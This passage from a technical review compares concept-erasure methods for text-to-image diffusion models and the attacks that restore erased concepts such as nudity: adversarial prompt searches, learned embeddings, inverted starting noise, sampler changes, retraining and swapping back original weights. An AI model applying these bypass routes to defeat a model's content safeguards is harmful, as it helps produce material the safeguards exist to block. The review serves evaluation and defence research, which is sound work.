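The completion test gives the erased model much less information. The original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model runs the rest. When the erased model takes over, the image is still mostly noise, though its rough layout has begun to form. The model erased with gradient ascent turned very few of these images into the erased object, so the layout does not force the object to appear. The much higher rates for UCE and ESD therefore reflect those models' remaining ability to generate the object.

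A low rate is harder to interpret. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, test completion on their own method, HiRM-S, which retrains only the first block of the text encoder. The denoising network is unchanged and can still draw the object, yet HiRM-S scored only 9.4%, against 32.5% for ESD-u after five steps. Their figures for ESD-x, ESD-u and UCE match those of Lu and colleagues to the last digit. They presumably copied them, so the comparison is not an independent replication.

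HiRM-S may do well on the completion test because the prompt still names the object while the model completes the image. The altered encoder would encode that name as something else, which would steer the partly completed image away from the object. Whatever the cause, a model can pass this test without having lost the concept.

### Adding noise

Noise-based probing gives the model an ordinary prompt for the concept but no part of the picture, and adds random noise to the image after each denoising step. If the erasure only steers generation away from the concept, some of this noise may push the image back toward it.

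This recovered the object in 21.9% of cases for UCE, 30.7% for ESD-x and 27.7% for ESD-u. But Lu and colleagues generated 24 images for each prompt, with different amounts of noise, and kept the one that CLIP judged closest to the concept. Without added noise, ESD-u's rate was 1%. If each of the 24 images independently had that chance of showing the object, at least one would show it 21% of the time. The images probably aren't fully independent, but repeated attempts could account for much of the result.

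Changing the sampler, the program that carries out the denoising steps, can also undo some of the erasure. The erased concepts almost never appeared with the sampler Lu and colleagues had used, which adds no new noise during generation. Two common samplers that do add noise brought them back in 17% to 18% of images for UCE, about 20% for ESD-x and 13% to 14% for ESD-u. These rates are lower than the 69% from inpainting, but they are better evidence that the models can still draw the concept, because changing the sampler is an ordinary choice of setting and doesn't require supplying a picture or searching for an unusual prompt.

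Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise gives the model a chance of producing the concept. The proof assumes that traces of the concept remain, so it can't be evidence that they do.

The last test by Lu and colleagues tracks what replaces the concept as the erasure gets stronger. Gradient ascent tended to settle on one consistent substitute, as we would expect from destruction, while ESD-x and ESD-u produced more varied images. Lu and colleagues concede that avoidance can also lead to a consistent substitute. UCE, for example, would produce one by design if a developer redirected "church" to "house".

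### M-ErasureBench

*M-ErasureBench* (December 2025) supplied the earlier comparison of embeddings learned on the original and the erased models. It also tests adversarial prompts and starting noise taken from pictures, and it includes Receler, a method that uses adversarial training. The table gives the average share of images that show the erased object:

| Input | SD 1.4 (%) | ESD (%) | UCE (%) |
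|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 96.1 | 26.5 | 18.5 |
| Adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell | 95.0 | 66.7 | 36.9 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | – | 41.2 | 35.7 |
| The same, from slightly noisy pictures | – | 74.0 | 54.2 |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | – | 91.1 | 90.4 |
| Starting noise from the original model, empty prompt | – | 57.3 | 95.2 |
| Starting noise from the erased model, empty prompt | – | 92.9 | 94.9 |

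Adversarial prompts widened the gap between ESD and UCE from 8 to 30 percentage points. This is consistent with the nudity tests, in which UCE resisted Ring-A-Bell better than ESD-u. Results varied widely between objects. The adversarial prompts raised ESD's rate from 10% to 69% for birds, but only from 19% to 32% for frogs.

Embeddings learned on the erased models succeeded more often in the benchmark than in Lu and colleagues' tests. One reason may be that the benchmark uses a separate embedding for each reference picture, which is easier to find than one embedding for many pictures. Its detector is also less strict than an ImageNet classifier.

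Adding a little random noise to the reference pictures, which the researchers intended to shift the embedding's meaning, made embeddings from the original model much more effective. The result fits Han and colleagues' suggestion that embeddings farther from the concept's name survive erasure better, although the benchmark doesn't report how far these embeddings moved.

### Starting noise taken from a picture

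Image editors often run the denoising steps backwards, from a finished picture to a starting noise that would produce it. *M-ErasureBench* does this with pictures of the erased object and then generates a new image from the recovered noise.

When the erased model did both steps with an empty prompt, the object came back in 92.9% of images for ESD, 94.9% for UCE and 94.4% for Receler. These rates are almost as high as the 96.1% for SD 1.4 itself, so the test can barely distinguish the methods. Running the same model backwards and then forwards roughly reproduces the picture, and Xiang and colleagues found that this happens even with an untrained network, so the test reveals little about what erasure removed.

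*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) responds to this objection. It argues that if a model could still produce a good picture of an effectively erased concept, the picture should need a very unlikely starting noise. It finds instead that the starting noise for pictures of an erased concept is as likely as the noise for ordinary pictures, and takes this as a sign that the model has not forgotten the concept.

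But a high likelihood does not mean that the noise contains no information about the picture. The program normally draws the starting noise $z$ from a standard normal distribution, for which

$$\log p(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert_2^2 + \text{constant}$$

The likelihood depends only on the vector's length, so a random vector and one that precisely encodes a church in its 16,384 numbers have the same likelihood if they are the same length. But a user has practically no chance of drawing the church vector by accident.

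The results are more informative when the original SD 1.4 produces the noise and the erased model is used only for the second step. With an empty prompt, the object appeared in 95.2% of images from UCE, nearly the same rate as with UCE's own noise. UCE works by redirecting words, so without a prompt the edited model behaves much like the original. For ESD, the rate fell to 57.3%, so ESD evidently changed how the network forms images even without a prompt.

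The fall for ESD may not be specific to the erased object. Any substantial change to the network could stop it from reproducing pictures encoded for the original model, and the benchmark doesn't control for this by repeating the test with pictures of other objects. When the noise came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the rate rose to 89.9% for ESD but fell to 78.1% for UCE. This contradicts the paper's statement that the change of source raised the rate in general, and the paper's explanation doesn't account for the two rates moving in opposite directions.

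The benchmark's proposed repair, IRECE, gives a rough idea of how much the supplied picture contributes. Early in generation, it finds the part of the image that matches the concept's name and replaces it with fresh noise. With starting noise from the erased model and an empty prompt, this cut the rate of apparent recovery from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. Much of that recovery depended on information about the object that was already in the image. The remainder may not come from the model either, because the surroundings stay in place and the replaced area may miss parts of the object.

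### Completing a picture without a prompt

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, use a similar test on larger models. They take a picture of the concept from the original model, add noise up to 60% of the way back to the start of the denoising process, and let the erased model remove the noise with an empty prompt. A classifier then gives its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the result still shows the concept. For nudity on SDXL, ESD scored 0.87 and UCE scored 0.84. On FLUX, they scored 0.78 and 0.75.

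Deng and colleagues conclude that the concepts remain in the models' internal representations. But for ESD and UCE, a simpler test already shows that much of the concept remains. On SDXL, the number of exposed body parts on I2P fell only from 694 to 317 with ESD and to 354 with UCE. After ESD erased ten objects at once in their experiment, plain prompts still produced the objects 77.8% of the time, down from 87.2%. UCE's model collapsed in that experiment and received no audit score.

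The study also gives no audit score for the unedited models, so we can't tell how much of the 0.87 is due to the noisy picture alone. Its second score is hard to use because the paper defines it as similarity to the original picture but treats a high value as successful erasure.

### Retraining

Liu and Zhang retrained an erased model on pictures of the concept. This gives the model even more information than a half-formed image does, because the pictures can change its weights.

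Some of Liu and Zhang's results are hard to explain as the return of a suppressed ability. After UCE had erased chain saws, retraining with DreamBooth raised recognition to 98.5%, well above the original model's 77.25%, so the model probably learned something from the new pictures. UCE had barely erased golf balls, and retraining lowered their recognition from 68.5% to 15%.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (November 2026) found that Van Gogh's style also returned quickly after erasure. The researchers froze the erased models and trained a small add-on for 100 steps, using one picture per step. The style then appeared in at least 81.5% of images from ESD and UCE. The paper's own method, CeFlune, suppressed the style in 99% of images before retraining and in none afterwards. A method's success at suppressing a concept under ordinary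 prompts is evidently a poor guide to how long it withstands retraining.

Retraining can also teach a model something new, so neither study shows that the concept survived the erasure. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) avoid much of this problem in *Unstable Unlearning* by fine-tuning erased copies of SD 1.4 and 2.1 on seemingly unrelated images. They found that erased concepts could still return. If the new images don't show the concept, the model can't have learned it from them, so the ability must have survived the erasure in some form. This is stronger evidence of avoidance than a quick recovery after training on images of the concept itself.

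### How well the filter reading fits each method

UCE closely fits the description of an input filter. In *M-ErasureBench*, when the starting noise came from the UCE model itself, the object returned in 94.9% of images with an empty prompt, 91.2% with its name as the prompt, and 74.7% with the prompt "image". Compared with the empty prompt, the erased name lowered the rate only slightly, and less than an ordinary word did, as we would expect if UCE had disconnected the name and left the rest of the model alone.

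The evidence on ESD-x supports the same conclusion less directly. ESD-x edits the same layers as UCE, and when Lu and colleagues used learned embeddings and half-formed images to recover erased objects, they succeeded almost equally often with both methods.

The evidence that the concept is still in the network is weaker for ESD-u. Learned embeddings recovered its erased objects less often, and five extra steps by the original model raised its completion rate by only 4 percentage points, compared with 17 for ESD-x and 19 for UCE. This is consistent with ESD-u weakening the layers that form the object as well as their response to its name.

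But that damage is easy to repair. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (April 2026), fine-tuning on 50 images brought golf balls back after ESD-u, while ESD-x was about four times as resistant. The paper attributes this to ordinary fine-tuning updating the same weights that ESD-u changed, which can directly reverse the edit. ESD-u is therefore harder than ESD-x to defeat by searching for inputs but easier to undo by retraining, a difference that is lost when both are called avoidance. The study could not compare them fairly with UCE because its UCE model still drew golf balls 80% of the time before any retraining.

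## Erasure methods trained against attacks

ESD and UCE act on the inputs that the developer lists, so attackers can succeed by finding others. Since late 2023, researchers have tried to fix this by including attacks in the erasure process. The developer erases the concept, searches for an input that brings it back, erases that input too, and repeats. In research on image classifiers, this approach is called adversarial training.

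The search has to be fast because it runs many times during training. At 26 minutes per prompt, running UnlearnDiffAtk at each of ESD's 1,000 training steps would take 18 days. Most of these methods therefore train against a simplified attack, and resisting that attack is weak evidence of resisting others. A better test uses a different kind of search, and the best test is an attack designed by someone who knows how the defence works. White-box searches such as P4D don't meet that standard because they use the same procedure against every defence.

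### RECE: repeating the closed-form edit

RECE, which Gong, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), starts with an ordinary UCE edit. It then calculates which embedding would undo that edit. Let $c$ be the embedding of "nudity", and let $W_i^{\text{old}}$ and $W_i^{\text{new}}$ be the key and value matrices before and after the edit. RECE finds the embedding $c'$ that minimises

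$$\sum_i \lVert W_i^{\text{new}} c' - W_i^{\text{old}} c \rVert_2^2 + \mu \lVert c' \rVert_2^2$$

The sum is small when the edited layers turn $c'$ into the keys and values that "nudity" used to produce. Like UCE's own objective, this is a least-squares problem, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$c' = \Big(\mu I + \sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top} W_i^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1} \Big(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top} W_i^{\text{old}}\Big)\, c$$

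UCE's formula then redirects $c'$ to the empty prompt, and the next round starts from the new matrices.

In the three-dimensional example, UCE redirected "church" to "house", but the input $(3, -2, 0)$ still produced the old output for "church". With $\mu = 0$, RECE's formula finds exactly this input. Redirecting it to "house", with the same settings as before, changes its output from $(1, 0, 0)$ to about $(0.05, 0.95, 0)$. The word "church" now keeps about 6% of its old output, down from a third. One input still produces the full original output, but it is now $(-183, 184, 0)$, about 70 times as long as the previous one, and a text encoder is unlikely to produce such an extreme input. The second edit also distorts the output for "house", which moves to $(0.06, 0.94, 0)$ even though "house" is on the preservation list.

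The term with $\mu$ is meant to limit such damage. If $c'$ were zero, the two brackets in UCE's formula would cancel and the matrices would not change, so RECE favours embeddings with a small norm. Gong and colleagues found that without this term, the model drew unrelated things poorly. When erasing nudity, they also stopped early, after three rounds, because the derived embeddings no longer produced nude images and erasing them would only have harmed the model.

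Five rounds take 3.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card, compared with 1.2 seconds for UCE and about an hour for ESD. The results for nudity were:

| | ESD-u | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed body parts on I2P (646 before erasure) | 121 | 186 | 66 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk success (%) | 66.2 | 79.6 | 65.5 |
| P4D success (%) | 63.4 | 80.3 | 64.8 |
| Ring-A-Bell success (%) | 69.7 | 33.1 | 13.4 |
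| FID, measured from the original model's images | 3.73 | 1.82 | 2.82 |
| CLIP score (31.33 before erasure) | 30.45 | 31.26 | 30.95 |

The Ring-A-Bell figures match those in Shi and colleagues' 2026 comparison of the same methods. Shi and colleagues probably reused the figures, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

RECE never searches over tokens, so all three attacks were new to it. It resisted Ring-A-Bell, which doesn't use the erased model, much better than UCE did. But the two white-box attacks still succeeded on about two thirds of the prompts, as often as they did on plain ESD. The algebra suggests that RECE removes what UCE left of the listed word, but that a token search can still find related words in other directions. UCE multiplies all the matrices by one linear transformation, so when $\mu = 0$ and the edit list has a single concept, $c'$ always lies on the straight line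 through the erased word and its replacement. More rounds move it further along the same line. In the example, most of the embedding of "cathedral" lay in a direction that "church" doesn't use, and RECE leaves that part unchanged, just as UCE did. An attack designed around RECE would concentrate on such directions, but Gong and colleagues did not test one.

Starting erasure from a word also carries over the model's associations with that word. Given the prompt "nudity", SD 1.4 generates almost only images of women. On I2P, RECE cut detections of female nudity from 204 to 8, but detections of male nudity only from 56 to 10.

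### RACE and Receler: adversarial training in the image network

RACE, from Kim, Min and Yang, in *R.A.C.E* (2024), adds a search to every training step of ESD. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RACE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c + \delta, t) - \epsilon_{\text{target}} \rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{target}}$ is ESD's target and $\delta$ is a small shift in the text embedding. Before each update, the program looks for the shift, within a fixed limit, that does most to bring the concept back. The model then learns to steer away from the concept for that shifted embedding too, so the edit covers a neighbourhood around the word.

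The search is affordable because it considers only one denoising step at a time. Kim and colleagues first checked on an ESD model that a shift computed at a single step could restore nudity. These are their results for ESD and RACE, with success rates and recognition in per cent:

| Erased concept | UnlearnDiffAtk, ESD | UnlearnDiffAtk, RACE | P4D, ESD | P4D, RACE | FID, ESD | FID, RACE | Other classes, ESD | Other classes, RACE |
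|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 80 | 47 | 75 | 49 | 18.9 | 25.2 | – | – |
| Church | 68 | 38 | 58 | 26 | 19.7 | 23.9 | 57 | 53 |
| Parachute | 60 | 38 | 48 | 24 | 19.7 | 26.4 | 57 | 41 |
| Golf ball | 16 | 6 | 16 | 10 | 20.6 | 25.4 | 45 | 35 |

RACE lowers every attack success rate by at least a third, but image quality falls in every row of the table. When parachutes are the erased concept, RACE also lowers the model's accuracy on other objects by 16 points.

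Kim and colleagues tried adjusting this trade-off to favor either image quality or robustness. A penalty on changes to the weights improved the nudity model's FID only slightly, from 25.2 to 24.4, while UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate rose from 47% to 62%. Erasing three related words as well lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate by one point and P4D's by seven, but FID worsened to 31.0.

RACE trains only on small shifts around one embedding, so its training did not include the token searches. Many of the attacks that still succeed probably use prompts outside the range of those shifts. Training on larger shifts would cover more of these prompts, but also more harmless ones. Kim and colleagues did not report an attack designed to search outside the trained range.

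Receler leaves the original weights unchanged. It adds small eraser modules to the cross-attention layers and trains them to steer away from the concept, much as ESD does, while also training a prompt to bring the concept back. It limits the modules' effect to the parts of the image that respond to the concept's name, which should spare the rest. But the modules are separate components, and Novello and Tonello point out that a user can detach such additions. The main argument for ESD was that it avoids this weakness.

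### AdvUnlearn: moving the edit into the text encoder

AdvUnlearn also combines ESD's objective with a search for adversarial prompts, but it trains the text encoder and leaves the image network unchanged. An extra term keeps the model's response to a set of harmless prompts close to the original. The developers chose the encoder because adversarial training of the image network degraded image quality too much, and because training the encoder gave better robustness.

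*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites that robustness result to support its own edit to the encoder. It also argues that even a small change to the image network can have unexpected effects, because the network typically runs about 50 times per picture. Removing a concept from the text embedding should be enough, it argues, because the embedding carries most of the prompt's meaning into the image.

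Another possible reason is that AdvUnlearn, unlike ESD and UCE, changes a prompt's embeddings, so a prompt that used to produce an image of the concept may now produce something else. But the image network can still generate the concept, and anyone who has the weights can download SD 1.4's original text encoder for free and put it back.

AdvUnlearn comes from much the same team as UnlearnDiffAtk, and the search it uses in training resembles that attack. Its good results against UnlearnDiffAtk are therefore partly due to having trained on a similar attack. RECORD and Concept Inversion, which search in other ways, were far more successful against it.

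### Does the training attack cover the concept?

STEREO (2025) works in two stages. The first alternates between erasing the concept and searching for learned embeddings that bring it back. The second returns to the original weights and erases everything the search found in one pass, so the damage from the intermediate edits doesn't accumulate. STEREO resisted Concept Inversion far better than ESD did, but its own search closely resembles that attack, so the test was similar to what STEREO had been trained against.

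Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, argue that most of these methods train on the wrong examples. They also propose their own method, S-GRACE, and compare it with earlier ones. Their results for nudity on SD 1.4, with success rates in per cent, are:

| Method | No attack | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
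| Unedited SD 1.4 | 92.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 31.34 | 14.05 |
| ESD | 14.0 | 75.0 | 26.1 | 80.0 | 30.12 | 14.36 |
| RECE | 15.5 | 64.8 | 13.4 | 65.5 | 30.95 | 14.45 |
| RACE | 5.0 | 49.0 | 19.7 | 47.0 | 29.42 | 16.05 |
| Receler | 26.8 | 31.2 | 1.1 | 42.3 | 31.02 | 14.10 |
| STEREO | 3.5 | 29.6 | 7.8 | 31.0 | 30.23 | 15.70 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.8 | 19.7 | 16.9 | 21.1 | 29.30 | 15.04 |
| S-GRACE | 2.1 | 14.8 | 5.6 | 12.7 | 29.44 | 15.01 |

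Some of these figures come from the original papers and others from new runs, so small differences mean little. The table doesn't include UCE, but Gong and colleagues' rates of about 80% for both white-box attacks would put it level with ESD.

The two methods that resist UnlearnDiffAtk best, AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE, lose about two points of CLIP score, so their images match the captions less well. Receler and RECE keep nearly all of the original score but are much easier to defeat. Plain prompts produce nudity more often after Receler than after ESD, but attacks raise that rate much less than they do for ESD.

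For objects, the same comparison gives these success rates for UnlearnDiffAtk, in per cent:

| Method | Church | Parachute | Garbage truck | Tench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 68 | 60 | 30 | 42 |
| RECE | 54 | 40 | 12 | 10 |
| RACE | 38 | 38 | 4 | 14 |
| Receler | 6 | 36 | 2 | 6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 6 | 14 | 2 | 8 |
| S-GRACE | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Robust erasure damages the model less for objects than for nudity. AdvUnlearn's CLIP scores for the four objects stay between 30.8 and 31.0, compared with 29.3 for nudity. Garbage trucks have few closely related concepts, whereas nudity overlaps with every picture of a person. RACE is an exception, because its 4% attack success rate for garbage trucks comes with an FID of 26.1, nearly twice the original model's 14.05. General damage to the model may therefore account for some of its resistance.

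To support their criticism, Yin and colleagues wrote 200 prompts about each concept and averaged the prompts' embeddings. They measured the distance from that point to each method's average adversarial example. For nudity, the distance was 188 for RACE and Receler, 108 for AdvUnlearn and 23 for S-GRACE, and the attack success rates fell in roughly the same order. S-GRACE used only 32 examples, while AdvUnlearn used 1,000. Yin and colleagues conclude that where the examples lie matters more than how many there are.

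The other concepts fit this less well. For churches, RACE and Receler are almost equally far away, at 204.7 and 204.5, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds 38% of the time against RACE and 6% against Receler. An average also doesn't show how widely the examples spread. The two closest methods for nudity, AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE, both train the text encoder, which could by itself explain their robustness. The number of examples evidently matters too, because S-GRACE's own failure rate on nudity was 45% with 16 examples and 13% with 32.

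S-GRACE starts its search from related words supplied by a language model and keeps the resulting input $a$ close to the concept's name $p$. It then trains the text encoder $\tau_\theta$ to minimise

$$\lVert \tau_\theta(a) - \tau(a) \rVert_2^2 - \alpha \lVert \tau_\theta(a) - \tau(p) \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert \tau_\theta(u) - \tau(u) \rVert_2^2$$

where $\tau$ is the original encoder and $u$ an unrelated prompt. The middle term pushes the adversarial input away from the concept, and the other two hold the encoder in place. When Yin and colleagues removed either of those two terms, the attack success rate on nudity fell to zero, but FID rose from 15 to about 90. The model had become perfectly robust by losing the ability to draw much of anything.

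S-GRACE's search uses a noise-prediction signal like UnlearnDiffAtk's, so its best results are also against an attack similar to the one it was trained against. It does much worse on broader concepts, with UnlearnDiffAtk succeeding 38% of the time for violence and 73% for illegal activity.

### TEA: training without an attack

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, train the text encoder without searching for adversarial prompts at all. TEA, short for text encoder alignment, uses 50 prompts that describe nudity, each paired with five harmless "anchor" prompts for a similar scene. A small second network, the discriminator $D$, learns to tell which kind of prompt a token's output vector came from, and the encoder learns to fool it. The encoder's loss is

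$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_{\text{adv}}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log(1 - D(h^c))\right] + \lambda_{\text{pres}}\, \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos(h^a, h^a_{\text{old}})\right]$$

where $h^c$ is a token's vector in a nudity prompt, and $h^a$ and $h^a_{\text{old}}$ are a token's new and original vectors in an anchor prompt. The first term makes nudity prompts look like anchors to the discriminator. The second keeps the anchors where they were.

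A short theorem motivates this design. Let $R_c$ be the probability that a nudity prompt produces nudity and $R_a$ the same probability for an anchor. Then

$$R_c \le R_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d$$

where $d$ runs from 0 to 2 and measures how well the best available classifier can tell the two sets of encoder outputs apart. If no classifier can do so, nudity prompts are no more dangerous than anchors, even though the image network has not changed.

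The guarantee covers the average over a given set of prompts, however, and an attacker looks for exceptions. A strange string of tokens might have almost no weight in that average and still work. TEA's resistance to attack therefore rests on the experiments. On SD 1.4 they gave:

| | MMA (%) | Ring-A-Bell (%) | P4D (%) | FID from original | CLIP score | Time to erase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
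| Unedited | 93.2 | 98.1 | 86.4 | – | 31.45 | – |
| UCE | 75.5 | 21.5 | 33.1 | 11.75 | 31.28 | 2 seconds |
| ESD | 45.6 | 26.2 | 26.1 | 11.96 | 30.55 | 0.7 hours |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 14.37 | 29.17 | 15 hours |
| TEA | 1.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 13.96 | 30.72 | 5 seconds |

TEA is as robust as AdvUnlearn, keeps more of the CLIP score, and takes seconds instead of hours. Both methods still change ordinary images more than ESD and UCE do.

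The three attacks in the table are fixed lists of adversarial prompts (MMA is another published collection), so they test whether prompts found elsewhere transfer. P4D defeats AdvUnlearn 1.1% of the time in the table but 19.7% of the time in Yin and colleagues' comparison, which ran the search on each erased model. The detector settings also differ, but results from a fixed list are clearly a poor guide to how often a fresh search would succeed. Farashah and colleagues also ran white-box versions of UnlearnDiffAtk, MMA and Ring-A-Bell, and TEA had the lowest failure rate against all three, although it trains on no attack. They report no test with learned embeddings, which had exposed AdvUnlearn's weakness, and they leave retraining attacks to future work.

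One experiment helps explain why word-based edits don't fully remove a concept. Aligning only the words that express nudity raised the MMA attack's success rate from 1.2% to 28.3%. The vectors of the other words still carried some of the meaning, so the image network could recover the concept from them.

### Robust erasure on newer models

TEA needs only a text encoder that the developer can train separately, so it carries over to newer models fairly easily. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it cut the success rates of the same three attacks from 38–47% to 5–11%, while the CLIP score fell from 32.25 to 31.13. Farashah and colleagues then loaded two of the edited encoders, without further training, into FLUX.1-dev, which uses encoders of the same design. MMA's success rate fell from 67.9% to 12.2%, but Ring-A-Bell's fell only from 72.2% to 48.1%. Many of the remaining detections were false alarms on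 clothed people. LlavaGuard, a model that classifies the safety of a whole image, flagged 46.8% of the Ring-A-Bell images before the edit and 16.5% after it.

The ease of the swap is also a weakness. If an edited encoder fits into FLUX without any adjustment, so does the original one.

Kumar and colleagues try to avoid this problem with BLOCK, which edits the layer that passes the text encoder's output to the image network. They replace the layer with a transcoder, a small network trained to reproduce the layer's output from a few active features at a time:

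$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}} x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad y = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. To erase a concept, BLOCK finds the features that the concept's name activates and rewrites their columns in $W_{\text{dec}}$, so that together they produce the output for an empty prompt. UCE's moderation edit has the same aim, but BLOCK works on separate features instead of whole embeddings.

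BLOCK's training doesn't include attacks, and yet it resists them better than UCE. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Model and attack | Unedited | UCE | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, Ring-A-Bell | 58.1 | 43.4 | 25.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, UnlearnDiffAtk | 63.7 | 52.8 | 34.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, P4D | 67.3 | 41.2 | 35.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev, Ring-A-Bell | 28.4 | 24.5 | 15.6 |
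| FLUX.1-dev, UnlearnDiffAtk | 29.2 | 26.1 | 12.3 |

UCE barely lowers the attack success rates on FLUX, although it removed most of the nudity FLUX generated from I2P prompts. The attacks were developed for Stable Diffusion's older design and succeed on fewer than a third of attempts on FLUX even with no erasure, so the 12.3% rate with BLOCK may be due as much to weak attacks as to BLOCK itself.

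BLOCK reduces image quality only slightly. Erasing nudity from FLUX raised FID by about 1.5 points, roughly a sixth of the increase that UCE caused. Training the transcoder takes 90 to 100 minutes once per model, each further concept takes about a second, and each image takes roughly half a second longer to generate. Kumar and colleagues stress that a user can't simply detach the transcoder, since the model needs something in its place. But if the model is open, anyone can get the original layer by downloading the unedited weights.

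On SDXL, repeating the closed-form edit brought mixed results. Novello and Tonello erased Van Gogh's and Monet's styles together. RECE lowered recognition of Van Gogh to 70%, compared with 82% after UCE, but left Monet at the same 86%. It also cut recognition of Picasso, whom nobody had asked to erase, to 76%, while UCE left it at 100%. Their own method, SPACE, adds a penalty on the absolute size of every entry in the matrix to UCE's objective:

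$$\min_W\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{UCE}}(W) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \lvert w_{ij} \rvert$$

The penalty sets 80% to 90% of the entries to zero, so the edit changes fewer weights by larger amounts. SPACE brought Van Gogh down to 68% and Monet to 74%, with Picasso at 92%. Novello and Tonello report that it also resists adversarial prompts better.

*FlowErase-RL* replaces ESD's target with reinforcement learning. For each prompt about nudity, the model generates a group of images and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The score is

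$$r = p_{\text{neutral}} - 2\,p_{\text{sensitive}} + \mathrm{CLIP}(x, c^{\top})$$

where the first two terms come from a nudity classifier and the last measures how well the image $x$ matches a clean version of the prompt, $c^{\top}$. Training switches between this score and a second one that rewards faithful images for unrelated prompts, giving more time to whichever goal needs it.

On FLUX.1 Schnell, FlowErase-RL left 4.9% of the unedited model's nudity detections under UnlearnDiffAtk, compared with 71.3% for ESD, even though it does not train on adversarial prompts. EraseAnything, an earlier method made for flow-matching models, left 87.1%, although it had removed more nudity than ESD on I2P. An erasure method can therefore suit the new architecture and still be easy to attack. These percentages count detected body parts, so they can't be compared with success rates per prompt. On I2P,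 FlowErase-RL reduced total detections from 602 to 53. Only detections of male genitalia rose, from 4 to 11, perhaps because the classifier that supplied the reward tended to miss them.

On FLUX, image quality did not suffer, and FID improved slightly from 22.0 to 21.3. On SD 1.4, the same method worsened FID from 34.9 to 56.4 and the CLIP score from 33.1 to 28.4. The researchers suggest that SD 1.4 is easier to erase concepts from and to damage because it is smaller.
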